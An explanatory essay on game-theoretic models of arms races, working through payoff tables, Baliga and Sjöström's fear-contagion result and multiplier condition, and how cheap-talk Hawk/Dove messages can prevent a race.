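# Arms races and negotiated agreements in game theory

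## Arms races as games, and what an agreement can change

An arms race is a competition in which rival states build up weapons in response to one another, or because each expects the other to build. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, became a common way to analyse such races after the Second World War. Many races leave both sides with more weapons, less money and no more safety than if neither had built anything. Much of the game-theoretic work starts from the question of why the two sides do not simply agree to skip such a race.

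The Coase theorem is economists' standard reason to expect rivals to negotiate an end to an arms race, but states often fail to meet its conditions. The theorem holds that rational parties who can bargain freely and pay each other any amount will agree on the outcome with the largest total payoff. *Bargaining and War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2013) applies it to war, which destroys resources, so the parties should make a deal instead. By the same reasoning, rivals should call off an arms race and share the savings. However, no court enforces contracts between countries, and rivals hide how badly they want something and how long they could fight for it. A concession today may also make the other side stronger tomorrow.

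### Two payoff tables

Suppose two countries, A and B, each decide once, simultaneously, whether to build a new weapon. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is overall for one side. If neither builds, each side's payoff is zero. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) derives the other payoffs from three quantities. A side that builds pays a cost c, whether or not its rival builds. If only one side builds, it also gains µ, and the other side loses d.

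Suppose c = 3, µ = 5 and d = 10. A country that arms alone gets 5 − 3 = 2. If both arm, each spends 3 and gains nothing, for a payoff of −3. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 0, 0 | −10, 2 |
| **A arms** | 2, −10 | −3, −3 |

A's best response to a given choice by B is the one that gives A the highest payoff. If B restrains, A gets 2 by arming and 0 by restraining. If B arms, A gets −3 by arming and −10 by restraining. So A arms either way, and by the same reasoning so does B. A pair of strategies that are best responses to each other is a Nash equilibrium, which Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, calls the basic solution concept of game theory. Neither side can gain by departing from it alone. Here the only equilibrium is for both to arm, although both countries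 would prefer the outcome in which both restrain and each gets 0.

Now cut the gain from arming alone from 5 to 1 and leave the rest as it was.

| Stag hunt | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 0, 0 | −10, −2 |
| **A arms** | −2, −10 | −3, −3 |

"Both arm" is still an equilibrium, because if B arms, A gets −3 by arming and −10 by restraining. But if B restrains, A now does best by restraining too, so "neither arms" is a second equilibrium, and it is the best outcome for both. The name "stag hunt" comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who will all eat well if everyone helps to trap a stag, but will lose it if one of them runs off after a rabbit. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) applies the story to arms, with disarmament as the stag.

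If B arms with probability p, A's average payoff is −2 − p from arming and −10p from restraint, so A arms once p exceeds 2/9, or about 22 per cent. If the loss from being left behind rises to 30, the threshold drops to about 7 per cent. A very vulnerable country will therefore start building on slight suspicion, which is why Jervis treats the fear of being exploited as the strongest force behind races of this kind.

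Officials have used reasoning much like that in these tables. Jervis reprints a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built, it would gain a defensive advantage; if only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off; if both built, the advantages would cancel and Britain would have spent a good deal of money. The memorandum recommended building. It omitted the case in which neither side built, which is needed to tell whether the game was a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma.

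### What each side cannot see

As Baliga and Sjöström note, it is hard to see why rational leaders would end up in the bad equilibrium if both governments know they are in the second table. But A does not see B's payoffs. Private information is what a player knows about itself but the other player does not. Game theorists call each possible version of a player a type.

In the 2004 model, a player's type is its cost of arming, which covers much more than the price of the hardware. A leader who wants to spend the money on fighting poverty has a high cost. A leader who enjoys the prestige of a nuclear arsenal, or who has to please a constituency that wants new weapons, has a low cost. If B has a cost of 0.5 in the second table, arming alone brings it 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is better than zero, so B builds regardless of what A does. Baliga and Sjöström call such a player a dominant strategy type.

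If A thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that B is an aggressive type, A arms, even though it would have preferred mutual restraint and has not misjudged anything. Even at 5 per cent, A may still be unsafe if it doesn't arm, because B is making the same calculation about A and may arm out of worry. The central results of the 2004 paper concern this regress. Under stated conditions, even a tiny chance of an aggressive type makes every type arm, and talk can then cut the probability of an arms race from one to almost zero.

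### Contracts, cheap talk and agreements that hold themselves up

An enforceable contract changes the payoffs. Suppose a court could fine any country 4 for arming. In the first table, the payoff from arming alone would fall from 2 to −2, restraint would become the best response to restraint, and the prisoner's dilemma would become a stag hunt. Both countries arming would still be an equilibrium unless the fine exceeded 7.

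No such court exists for states. Baliga and Sjöström argue that without a "World Court", an arms control treaty is pure cheap talk, meaning messages that have no direct effect on payoffs, bind no one and cannot be checked. Signing a treaty therefore does not by itself change the payoffs in either table.

Words might still matter, because they can change what each side expects. Jervis lists what makes cooperation more likely: larger gains from mutual restraint, smaller losses from being exploited, smaller gains from exploiting the other, larger losses from mutual non-cooperation, and a stronger expectation that the other side will cooperate. Words alone can change only the last of these. In the prisoner's dilemma that achieves nothing, since A arms even when it is certain that B will not. In the stag hunt it may be enough, because B wants to keep a promise of restraint if it believes A will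 keep its own. The result is a self-enforcing agreement, which each side honours out of its own interest without being compelled from outside.

Even in the stag hunt, a B that intends to arm still prefers A to restrain, because A's restraint raises B's payoff from −3 to −2. B therefore has a motive to sound peaceful whatever it plans, and A has a motive to discount what B says. Showing that talk can carry information anyway takes a fairly intricate argument.

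### From Richardson's equations to Kydd's spiral

The earliest formal models of arms races had no room for agreements at all. Lewis Richardson, writing in 1919, described a race with a pair of equations for how fast each side's stock of arms, x and y, changes:

dx/dt = ky − αx + g

dy/dt = lx − βy + h

Here k and l measure how strongly each side reacts to the other's weapons, α and β measure how strongly the burden of its own weapons restrains it, and g and h measure its standing grievances. Suppose the two sides are alike (k = l and α = β) and the grievances are positive. If k exceeds α, total armament grows without limit; if α exceeds k, it settles at (g + h)/(α − k). Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, objects that the states in these equations react automatically and make no choices. Such a model cannot explain why two governments keep arming when both see that the race leaves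 them worse off.

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, modelled the choices each side makes. He asked whether a small initial chance of attack could grow through a "multiplier" effect, as each side feared what the other feared, when both sides were rational. He illustrated this with a householder and a burglar who each might shoot for fear that the other is about to. In his book *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) gave each player 1 if nobody attacks, 0.5 for attacking alone, −0.5 for being the victim and 0 if both attack. He then added a known probability that a player attacks when it should not, through madness, accident or a mistake about its preferences.

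When that probability is 20 per cent for each player, restraint is worth 0.64 and attack 0.4 if the other player chooses restraint, so both hold back. At 80 per cent each, restraint is worth 0.04 and attack 0.1, and the game has become a prisoner's dilemma. The switch comes when either probability passes 50 per cent. Schelling was looking for a gradual build-up, but in this version the danger either stays at its original level or jumps to certainty. He did get mutual aggravation by assuming that people shoot out of nervousness instead of calculation, but that brought him back to a pair of differential equations with no decision rule. He then turned to groups that decide by vote, whose members have different thresholds, so that the vote for attack grows with the estimated danger. Baliga and Sjöström also credit him with a model in which the chance of a false alarm makes each side more likely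 to attack and the fear does spread. They add that talk cannot fix a faulty warning system. In the version with known probabilities, Schelling noticed that the remedy depends on how large they are. Where restraint is still the better choice, two players who could talk and check each other's understanding could reach an informal agreement with no incentive to cheat, but in the prisoner's dilemma only a binding agreement would work.

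Jervis supplied the political side of the argument with his security dilemma, the fact that many of the ways a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours. But Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy able to do that could also raid coasts and cut off colonies. Jervis attributed much of the damage to poor understanding, because leaders who think their own peaceful aims are obvious will take a rival's objections as proof of aggression.

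*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that neither game normally captures what makes cooperation between states hard, and that a security dilemma does not necessarily have the consequences people attribute to it. The two tables above leave out war, the sequence of moves and the quantities of weapons.

Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, showed that the spiral can arise without misunderstanding or psychological bias. In his model, some states are greedy and others are security seekers, and each state is unsure both of the other's kind and of what the other believes about it. A military build-up therefore gives the other state good reason to be suspicious. States can also signal benign aims through restraint, and weak states, or states that face high costs from racing and war, are especially likely to do so. The signal has to carry some risk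 because, Kydd notes, a concession with no military value would be cheap talk, and a greedy state would make it too. The model does not show how fear could spread from a handful of aggressors to everyone else, because with only a few kinds of state, security seekers have no reason to arm when greedy states are rare enough.

### The case for arming

The discussion so far treats weapons as the problem. Deterrence theorists hold that wars start because nobody has deterred an aggressor, and that an arms race can prevent a war by ensuring that an aggressor would lose more than it gained by starting one. Baliga and Sjöström concede that their 2004 paper cannot contribute to this debate, since they assume that mutual distrust is the danger. The players in their model choose whether to arm, but not whether to attack.

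In Fearon's model, two equal states decide in each period whether to add a unit of arms and then whether to attack. An attacker wins if it has at least m times as many arms as the defender. If m is 3, each state builds one unit and stops, because a second unit would give only a two-to-one advantage. If m is 2, they stop at two units each, and if m is 1.5, at three. Peace depends on these weapons, because if neither state had any, the first to build one unit could conquer the other. If reaching the stable level costs too much, the states fight at the outset instead. The model assumes that the states want each other's territory, since otherwise they would have nothing to deter. In the main version, they also know each other's preferences.

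Kydd's *Arms Races and Arms Control* models the hawks' view, with races arising from a real conflict of interest combined with doubt about whether one side can bear the strain of higher military spending. The model supports a common complaint that arms control is hardest to achieve when it is most needed. Jervis also saw that a government alert to the security dilemma is more likely to mistake an aggressor for a nervous defender of the status quo, as he thinks the British did with Hitler. Whether reassurance or deterrence works depends on the opponent's type, which a government cannot observe.

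### Fear, gain and shifting power

The right remedy for an arms race depends on why the sides are racing. Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985) compared how well unilateral action, tacit bargaining and negotiation reduce races driven by different preferences and uncertainties. What an agreement can do depends most on the sides' motives.

When fear drives an arms race, both sides would show restraint if each could be sure the other would too, but they lack believable information. Talk can supply it under some conditions, and so can restraint that an aggressor would lose too much by imitating. Baliga and Sjöström state that communication is useful in this kind of race, a stag hunt, but not in a prisoner's dilemma. They add that a large advantage from striking first would probably turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

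If a country would arm even when certain that its rival would not, reassurance won't stop it from arming. The rival's good faith only shows the country that it can get ahead safely. An agreement has to reduce the benefit of cheating, so the other side must be able to detect cheating and respond, for instance by resuming the race.

A shift in power can lead to conflict even when neither side has doubts about the other and both like the current terms. The side that expects to be weaker later has a reason to act now, because nothing will hold the other side to those terms once it is stronger. Jervis points out that leaders cannot bind themselves or their successors. In their later survey, Baliga and Sjöström describe the extreme case, in which even a small concession makes the recipient dramatically more likely to win a future war. There may then be no settlement that both sides prefer to fighting.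 When power is shifting, an agreement has to slow the shift or set terms that the stronger side will still want to keep afterward.

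## How a small chance of an aggressive rival makes both sides arm

In the stag hunt above, even a 5 per cent chance that B is a dominant strategy type could leave A unsafe, because B might arm out of fear of A even if it is not that type. How likely that is depends on how many possible versions of B have costs low enough that a small risk would frighten them into arming. Baliga and Sjöström designed their 2004 model to work this out.

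### The arms race game

With c for a player's own cost of arming, µ for the gain from arming alone and d for the loss from being left behind, the payoffs behind both earlier tables are:

| | Rival builds | Rival does not build |
|---|---|---|
| **Build** | −c | µ − c |
| **Do not build** | −d | 0 |

The two players' private costs are drawn independently from the same distribution, F, where F(c) is the probability that a player's cost is at most c. Costs can take any value from zero to a maximum, c-max, and a player learns nothing about its rival's cost from its own. Everything else is common knowledge, meaning that both players know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on. Baliga and Sjöström also assume that c-max is smaller than d, so even the most peaceful leader would rather build weapons than be the only one without them. At some loss of generality, they assume that a player's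 cost is the same whether or not the rival builds.

Suppose a player thinks its rival will build with probability p. If it builds, it pays c for certain and gains µ only if the rival holds back, so its average payoff is (1 − p)µ − c. If it doesn't build, its average payoff is −pd. It therefore builds if

c ≤ (1 − p)µ + pd.

The numbers in the stag hunt table give the 22 per cent threshold found earlier. Since the costs are independent, p is the same whatever a player's own cost. So a player that builds at one cost would also build at any lower cost. Its strategy can therefore be described by a single cutoff. The player builds if its cost is below the cutoff and holds back if its cost is above it.

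### How the fear spreads

Let costs be uniform between 0 and 1, so that every cost in that range is equally likely, and let d = 1.5 and µ = 0.05. A player with a cost below 0.05 is a dominant strategy type, and there is a 5 per cent chance of being one. Each player therefore knows that its rival builds with a probability of at least 5 per cent. Putting p = 0.05 into the formula gives 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 1.5, or about 0.12. A leader with a cost of 0.10 would prefer mutual restraint, but now builds as a precaution. Then at least 12 per cent of types build, which frightens leaders with somewhat higher costs, and so on:

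| Step | Least chance that the rival builds | Cost below which a player builds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 5% | 0.12 |
| 3 | 12% | 0.23 |
| 4 | 23% | 0.38 |
| 5 | 38% | 0.60 |
| 6 | 60% | 0.92 |
| 7 | 92% | everyone |

Each increase in the cutoff is 1.45 times the one before, because every extra percentage point of risk raises the cutoff by (d − µ)/100, or 0.0145, which leads another 1.45 per cent of types to arm. Starting with fewer dominant strategy types only delays the result. If µ is 0.001, one type in a thousand is aggressive by nature, and every type still arms after fifteen rounds of reasoning instead of six. If µ is zero, however, there is an equilibrium in which nobody arms.

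The players move only once, so these are steps in reasoning rather than successive moves. Leaders need not work through all of them. A leader who expects the other to build will build, and that expectation will be correct. The steps rule out any more hopeful expectation if both players are rational and know that about each other.

As in Kydd's model, fear cannot spread like this when there are only a few types. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) uses a version with only two types, a normal player and a bad one who always acts aggressively. A normal player gets 1 if both are peaceful, 0 if both are aggressive, g (less than 1) for being aggressive alone and −l for being peaceful alone. Two normal players can keep the peace as long as the chance of a bad type is no more than (1 − g)/(1 − g + l). With g = 0.5 and l = 1, the limit is one in three, so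 a 5 per cent chance does no harm. There is no intermediate type for the bad type to frighten.

Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, find a similar argument in Hobbes, who thought that because a few people take pleasure in conquest, others who would happily live within modest bounds must also seek more power to survive. Baliga and Sjöström also retell Thucydides' account of how Athens and Sparta came to fight. Envoys from Corcyra persuaded Athens to side with them against Corinth, Sparta's ally, by arguing that war with Sparta was coming anyway. Corinth's envoys urged Sparta to act before Athens grew stronger. In this account, neither Athens nor Sparta wanted war, but both correctly came to expect it. The story fits an equilibrium in which everyone is aggressive, but it doesn't show whether a peaceful equilibrium also existed.

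### The multiplier condition

The uniform distribution is only one possibility. For the fear to spread through any distribution, each type has to want to build when it expects every type with a lower cost to build. Leaving aside the small gain µ, a player with cost c who expects this loses F(c)d on average by holding back and c by building. The multiplier condition is that

F(c)d ≥ c for every cost c from 0 to c-max.

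The graph of F must lie on or above the line from the origin with slope 1/d. Every uniform distribution with c-max below d meets this condition. So does every concave F, one where low costs are at least as common as high ones.

Theorem 1 of the 2004 paper states that if the multiplier condition holds, then for any µ above zero there is exactly one equilibrium, in which both players build regardless of their costs. If the condition fails, then for small enough µ there is an equilibrium in which players hold back with positive probability.

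The proof of the first part is short. Everyone building is always an equilibrium, since c-max is below d. Suppose there were another equilibrium, in which some types hold back. Call the two players' cutoffs c₁ and c₂, and let c₁ be the lower one if they differ. A player whose cost is exactly c₁ must be indifferent between building and holding back, so

c₁ = (1 − F(c₂))µ + F(c₂)d.

Since d is larger than µ and F(c₂) is at least F(c₁), the right-hand side is at least (1 − F(c₁))µ + F(c₁)d, which is more than F(c₁)d. So c₁ is greater than F(c₁)d, which contradicts the multiplier condition. (If µ were at least as large as d, building would be dominant for everyone and there would be nothing to prove.)

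For the second part, suppose the condition fails at some cost c, so that c is greater than F(c)d. If µ is small enough, a player with that cost prefers to hold back even when it expects every lower type to build. A player with cost c-max prefers to build when it expects everyone else to. At some cost between these two, a player is indifferent, and that cost is the cutoff in an equilibrium in which players with higher costs hold back.

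Every type prefers mutual restraint to the race, since a payoff of 0 is better than −c. Under the multiplier condition, however, players cannot achieve restraint just by being optimistic about each other, because the race is the only outcome left once each player rules out choices that cannot be best responses.

### What stops the contagion

If d = 1.5 and µ = 0.05 as before, but F(c) = c³ on the range from 0 to 1, low costs become rare, and half of all types have costs above 0.79. The dominant strategy types still have costs below 0.05, but the chance of meeting one is about 1 in 8,000. That risk raises the cutoff only from 0.05 to 0.0502, and the process stops there. A player with a high cost expects the types below this cutoff to build, but it will meet one so rarely that it still prefers not to build.

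Peace is possible in this case but not guaranteed, since everyone building is still an equilibrium. If each side thought the other more than about 52 per cent likely to build, the same reasoning would raise the cutoff until everyone built. Peace also requires µ to be small. Once µ passes about 0.36, so that nearly 5 per cent of types are dominant strategy types, fear of those types leads everyone to build, as it does with uniform costs.

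Leaders who would never arm are a more reliable barrier. Let costs be uniform between 0 and 2 instead, so that a quarter of types have costs above d and would rather be left behind than build. Each increase in the cutoff is now only 0.725 times the one before, so the increases die away. *The Hobbesian Trap* gives a formula for the cutoff at which they stop:

cutoff = µ × c-max / (c-max − (d − µ)) = 0.1/0.55 ≈ 0.18.

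About 9 per cent of types build, compared with the 2.5 per cent who would build whatever the rival did. This is the only equilibrium. *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2009) describes a benign spiral that runs in the opposite direction. Since a quarter of types never build, the chance that the rival builds is at most 75 per cent, so nobody with a cost above 1.14 builds. That limits the rival's chance of building to 57 per cent, which lowers the cutoff to 0.87, and so on down to 0.18.

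Even a few such leaders make a difference. With costs uniformly distributed up to 1.6, only about 6 per cent of types never arm, yet only a third of types build. The certain race therefore depends heavily on the assumption that c-max is below d. That assumption is plausible if lacking the weapon would put a country's survival at risk. For a weapon that matters less, some possible leaders would accept being behind, and the chance of facing one reassures everyone else.

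Unequal reputations increase the danger. Baliga and Sjöström show that when one player is known to be more hostile on average, the other may behave more aggressively at the same cost. In the case with costs up to 2, suppose B's whole range is 0.2 lower, so that some possible leaders of B would enjoy building. A's cutoff then rises from 0.18 to 0.49 and B's to 0.40. If both leaders have a cost of 0.45, A builds and B does not, because A has more to fear.

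The contagion also depends on each side being unsure of the other's cost. If costs are again uniform between 0 and 1 but A's cost becomes common knowledge, B no longer has to wonder whether A is secretly aggressive, and A has to worry only about the 5 per cent of Bs who are dominant strategy types. There is an equilibrium in which A holds back whenever its cost is at least 0.12, and in those cases B also holds back unless it is a dominant strategy type. About 83 per cent of the time, neither side builds. If both costs are common knowledge, the figure can reach 90 per cent. A leader cannot make its cost common knowledge just by announcing it, but talk can still break the spiral, as the next section shows.

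### Why more uncertainty can make the race certain

A little uncertainty about payoffs need not disturb the peaceful equilibrium of a stag hunt. Harsanyi proved in 1973 that every equilibrium of a game with known payoffs is the limit of equilibria in nearby games where each player has a small amount of independent private information. Under Theorem 1, by contrast, the peaceful equilibrium disappears however rare the dominant strategy types are. Baliga and Sjöström point out that the two results are consistent, because Theorem 1 requires the multiplier condition, which fails when the players are nearly certain of each other's costs.

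For example, suppose each player's cost lies between 0.4 and 0.6 with a probability of 98 per cent, while d and µ stay at 1.5 and 0.05. Even if every type with a cost below 0.4 builds, the chance of meeting one is at most 2 per cent, so a player builds only if its own cost is below 0.08. Fear of an armed rival doesn't spread from types with costs below 0.08 to those with costs above 0.4, because there are almost no types in between. With a uniform distribution it does spread, because there are always types slightly less aggressive than those already frightened into building.

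Uncertainty about how strongly the rival prefers restraint can therefore cause an arms race even when both players are almost sure that the game is a stag hunt. With uniformly distributed costs and µ = 0.001, both players build weapons even though the chance that both have stag hunt preferences is 99.8 per cent.

A wider spread of costs can also make arming less likely. Raising the maximum cost from 1 to 2 increases the uncertainty but reduces the chance that a player arms from 100 to 9 per cent. More generally, a wide spread leaves only one equilibrium. Mason and Valentinyi (2003) prove this in *Independence and Heterogeneity in Games of Incomplete Information* for a large class of games in which types are spread widely enough and reveal little about each other. In such games, a player's estimate of what others will do hardly changes with its own type, so only one type can be indifferent.

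*Mutual Fear and Conflict* (Baliga, 2023) gives the corresponding condition for the arms race game when some types always arm and others never do. The density of costs, meaning the probability per unit of cost, must be below 1/(d − µ). With costs uniformly distributed from 0 to 2, the density is 0.5 and the limit is 0.69, so the condition holds. If there are types that always arm but no types that never do, everyone arms. In the opposite case, nobody does.

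### When both sides look at the same facts

Global games, which Carlsson and van Damme introduced in 1993, also lead to a single equilibrium, but in almost the opposite way. Each player observes the same underlying payoffs with a small error, so the players' information is highly correlated and each is nearly certain of the other's payoffs. As the errors shrink, players settle on the risk-dominant equilibrium. When the two sides are alike, this means each does what it would choose if it thought the other equally likely to build or hold back.

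In the arms race game, arming is risk dominant when the two players' costs sum to less than d + µ. With d = 1.5 and µ = 0.05, two players with costs close to 0.5 would arm by this criterion, and two with costs close to 0.9 would not. In the 2004 model with uniform costs, both pairs arm regardless of this difference, because neither player has any evidence about the other's cost.

*The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) gives an example of how badly cooperation can fail in the correlated case. Two countries are unsure whether military technology favours attack, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma, or defence, which would make it a stag hunt. One country observes the true balance and the other observes it with a tiny error. A country whose reading clearly favours attack will be aggressive. A country whose reading is slightly more favourable to defence thinks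 there is an even chance that the other's reading is less favourable to defence than its own. If it will cooperate only when the other is more likely than not to do so, it is aggressive too, and the same argument applies in turn to readings still more favourable to defence, without end. So two countries can fail to cooperate even when each is certain that they are in a stag hunt and that the other is certain of it too. This result depends on restraint being the riskier choice in the stag hunt, whereas the multiplier condition is about how common each type is.

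According to Baliga and Sjöström, Morris and Shin's *Heterogeneity and Uniqueness in Interaction Games* connects the two approaches by showing that either enough uncertainty or enough correlation can produce a single equilibrium. The cases in between are less settled.

### What independence and a single move leave out

Independence is a reasonable assumption if costs depend mainly on domestic politics, a leader's character or accidents such as access to fissile material from the former Soviet Union. It is much less reasonable if the two sides are competing over something whose value both must estimate. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of an oil field. A country that thinks the field is valuable has reason to expect that its rival does too and will therefore be hostile. This has two opposing effects in a game like the stag hunt. A country that is nearly aggressive becomes more afraid that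 its rival is aggressive, which strengthens the spiral. But if the two sides' types are closely related, each knows a good deal about the other's payoffs, and there may still be more than one equilibrium.

The direction of the spiral also depends on whether d is larger than µ. If µ, the gain from being aggressive alone, is larger than d, the loss from being the only peaceful side, the game may resemble chicken, in which a moderate player's best response to aggression is to back down. Sending soldiers into a disputed territory can create such a game if the losses from fighting would exceed the territory's value. Fear of an aggressive rival then makes some types of player more peaceful, though their caution encourages others to be bolder.

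In *The Hobbesian Trap*, Baliga and Sjöström deliberately leave out reputation by having the players move only once. The players also can't misread what the other side has done, since there is no earlier action to observe. Acemoglu and Wolitzky argue that this can make a one-shot model too optimistic, because in repeated play, tragic conflict between normal players can remain fairly likely even when they very rarely misread each other's actions.

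In another respect, the model is too pessimistic because each country moves only once. A country that holds back while its rival builds suffers the whole loss d because it cannot catch up later. Suppose it could see the rival's programme and respond in time to reduce that loss from 1.5 to 0.8. With costs uniform between 0 and 1 and µ still at 0.05, leaders with costs above 0.8 would never arm, and the spiral would stop at a cutoff of 0.20, so four out of five types would hold back.

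## How talk without enforcement can prevent the race

In the example with costs uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, both leaders build even when only one in a thousand possible leaders would want to arm against a peaceful rival. Baliga and Sjöström ask what changes if the leaders can talk first. In their extended game, each leader learns its own cost, both simultaneously make public cheap-talk announcements, and both then simultaneously decide whether to build.

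### Aumann's objection

There is good reason to expect such talk to be worthless. Robert Aumann argued in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990) that communication is particularly difficult in a stag hunt, because each player wants the other to cooperate whatever it plans to do itself. The same is true in the arms race game, where the rival's restraint is worth µ to a leader who builds and d to a leader who does not. If one message were better than the others at persuading the rival to hold back, every type of leader would send it. A message that every type sends carries no information, so the rival would be as afraid as before and the spiral would continue.

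Talk does fail to reassure in some models. In *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025), older players send messages to younger ones. Messages that don't affect the sender's payoff carry no information, because every type of sender wants the receiver to cooperate. Reassurance works only if sending it lowers the sender's payoff. Normal senders sometimes accept that loss after an alarming experience, and bad senders sometimes accept it to pass as normal.

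Free messages can carry information in the arms race game because all leaders want the rival to hold back, but only some also want to know what the rival will do. A leader who would match its rival's choice loses c − µ if it builds against a peaceful rival and d − c if it holds back against an armed one, so it benefits from being able to predict that choice. A type whose dominant strategy is to build has no use for this information. Different types may therefore choose different messages if one message makes the rival more likely to hold back and the other makes the rival's behaviour easier to predict.

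### Why tough leaders won't identify themselves

The simplest two-message scheme, in which leaders with low costs say "Hawk" and leaders with high costs say "Dove", does not prevent an arms race. A leader who hears "Hawk" will be inclined to arm in self-defence, so a leader with a low cost would rather say "Dove". Theorem A1 of the 2004 paper shows that, when the multiplier condition holds, an arms race follows with probability one for any cutoff ĉ such that types below it say "Hawk" and types above it say "Dove".

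The proof assumes that some types hold back and derives a contradiction. When two Hawks meet, both build, because the multiplier condition also holds within the low-cost group. A dominant strategy type, which builds whatever it hears, is willing to say Hawk only if this makes its rival at least as likely to hold back as saying Dove would. Since Hawks never hold back against each other, some Doves must hold back against Hawks. They would take that risk only if some Hawks held back against Doves.

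A leader whose cost is exactly ĉ must be indifferent between the two messages. It has the highest cost in the Hawk group, so if it says Hawk and hears Dove, it strictly prefers to hold back. Saying Hawk is therefore better for it than saying Dove and then always building, so to be indifferent, it must have a better plan after saying Dove. Some Doves build against other Doves, and this leader has the lowest cost of any Dove, so it builds against them too. Its better plan must therefore be to hold back against Hawks.

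If it does, every other Dove will also hold back against Hawks, since they all have higher costs. Every Hawk except the dominant strategy types will then hold back against Doves. Let p be the probability that a Hawk holds back against a Dove, and q the probability that a Dove holds back against another Dove. For the leader with cost ĉ, the advantage of saying Hawk is now at least

F(ĉ)(1 − p)(d − ĉ) + q(1 − F(ĉ))(ĉ − µ).

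This is positive, so the leader is not indifferent. Any reward large enough to make the most aggressive types identify themselves would also attract leaders who are supposed to say Dove.

### Putting the Hawks in the middle

In Baliga and Sjöström's solution, the most aggressive types send the same message as the most peaceful ones. Two cutoffs, cL and cH, divide leaders into three groups. Leaders with costs below cL are "very tough", a group that includes all the dominant strategy types. Those with costs from cL to cH are "fairly tough", and those with costs above cH are "normal". Fairly tough leaders say Hawk, while very tough and normal leaders say Dove.

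If both leaders say Hawk, neither builds weapons. If one says Hawk and the other says Dove, both build. If both say Dove, very tough leaders build and normal leaders hold back.

| | Rival very tough (Dove) | Rival fairly tough (Hawk) | Rival normal (Dove) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Very tough (Dove)** | Both build | Both build | Only the very tough leader builds |
| **Fairly tough (Hawk)** | Both build | Neither builds | Both build |
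| **Normal (Dove)** | Only the very tough leader builds | Both build | Neither builds |

In this equilibrium, two leaders who both say Hawk make peace. Every dominant strategy type says Dove, so only saying Hawk proves that a leader is not one. Two fairly tough leaders who have identified themselves this way are in an ordinary stag hunt, and each holds back because it expects the other to. After one Hawk and one Dove, each leader expects the other to build and does best by building too, since every cost is below d. The leaders could swap the two words without changing the outcome, provided that both knew the code.

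In most models of cheap talk, the types who send the same message form an unbroken range of values. Baliga and Sjöström cite Crawford and Sobel's 1982 model, in which one player has information and sends a message while the other acts. In their own model, the Dove group includes types at both ends of the range but not those in the middle. This is possible because both players talk and act, which gives the middle types a strong interest in matching each other's choices.

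### Why each group sends its message

Three equations determine the cutoffs. The first makes a leader with cost cL indifferent between saying Hawk and saying Dove with the intention of building whatever happens:

(5) [F(cH) − F(cL)]cL = (1 − F(cH))µ.

The left side is the leader's expected saving from saying Hawk, which is the cost of weapons it doesn't need when it meets another Hawk. The right side is its expected gain from posing as a Dove and arming alone against a normal leader.

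The second equation makes a leader with cost cH indifferent between saying Hawk and saying Dove sincerely, which means building only if the rival says Hawk:

(6) [1 − 2(F(cH) − F(cL))]cH = F(cL)d.

The left side is the extra amount this leader would expect to spend on weapons if it said Hawk, because it would then race against all the Doves instead of all the Hawks. The right side is what it would expect to lose, as a sincere Dove, to very tough leaders who pose as Doves.

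The third equation gives the cost c* at which a leader is indifferent between building and holding back after both have said Dove:

(7) (1 − F(cH))(µ − c*) − F(cL)c* = −F(cL)d.

In equilibrium, c* lies between cL and cH, so at that point very tough types prefer to build and normal types prefer not to.

In the earlier example, costs are uniform between 0 and 1, d = 1.5 and µ = 0.05. The equations then give cL = 1/8, cH = 3/8 and c* = 7/24, or about 0.29. One-eighth of leaders are very tough, a quarter are fairly tough and five-eighths are normal.

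A leader who says Hawk faces an armed rival three times in four, compared with three times in eight for a leader who says Dove. But a leader who says Hawk knows what its rival will do once it hears the rival's message. If both leaders say Dove, neither knows what the other will do, because one in six leaders who say Dove is very tough.

Solving for the average payoffs shows how three leaders with different costs weigh these advantages:

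| Leader's cost | Say Hawk | Say Dove, always build | Say Dove sincerely | No talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 (very tough) | −0.060 | **−0.049** | −0.208 | −0.080 |
| 0.25 (fairly tough) | **−0.188** | −0.219 | −0.250 | −0.250 |
| 0.60 (normal) | −0.450 | −0.569 | **−0.338** | −0.600 |

The very tough leader poses as a Dove because it cares most about finding its rival unarmed. The normal leader finds weapons so expensive that it would rather accept some risk of being left behind than race against three rivals in four. For the fairly tough leader, weapons are too cheap to make the normal leader's gamble attractive, but too expensive to make it want to arm against everyone. By saying Hawk, it at least avoids arming against other fairly tough leaders.

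Baliga and Sjöström show that every type of leader does better with talk than without it, where an arms race is certain and each leader pays its full cost of building. A leader can still build regardless of the messages, and it gains µ if its rival does not build.

### How removing the middle blocks the contagion

The spiral can continue only if there are leaders at every level of cost. When the fairly tough leaders say Hawk, they leave a gap in the range of costs among those who say Dove, which stops the spiral.

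In the example, dominant strategy types make up 5 per cent of all leaders and about 7 per cent of Doves. Fear of them would lead any Dove with a cost below about 0.15 to build, including all the very tough leaders. Very tough leaders are one-sixth of all Doves, and fear of them would lead any Dove with a cost below 0.29 to build. But no Dove has a cost between 0.125 and 0.375, so nobody else builds. Had the fairly tough leaders stayed in the pool, they would have built too, and fear of them would have led everyone else to build.

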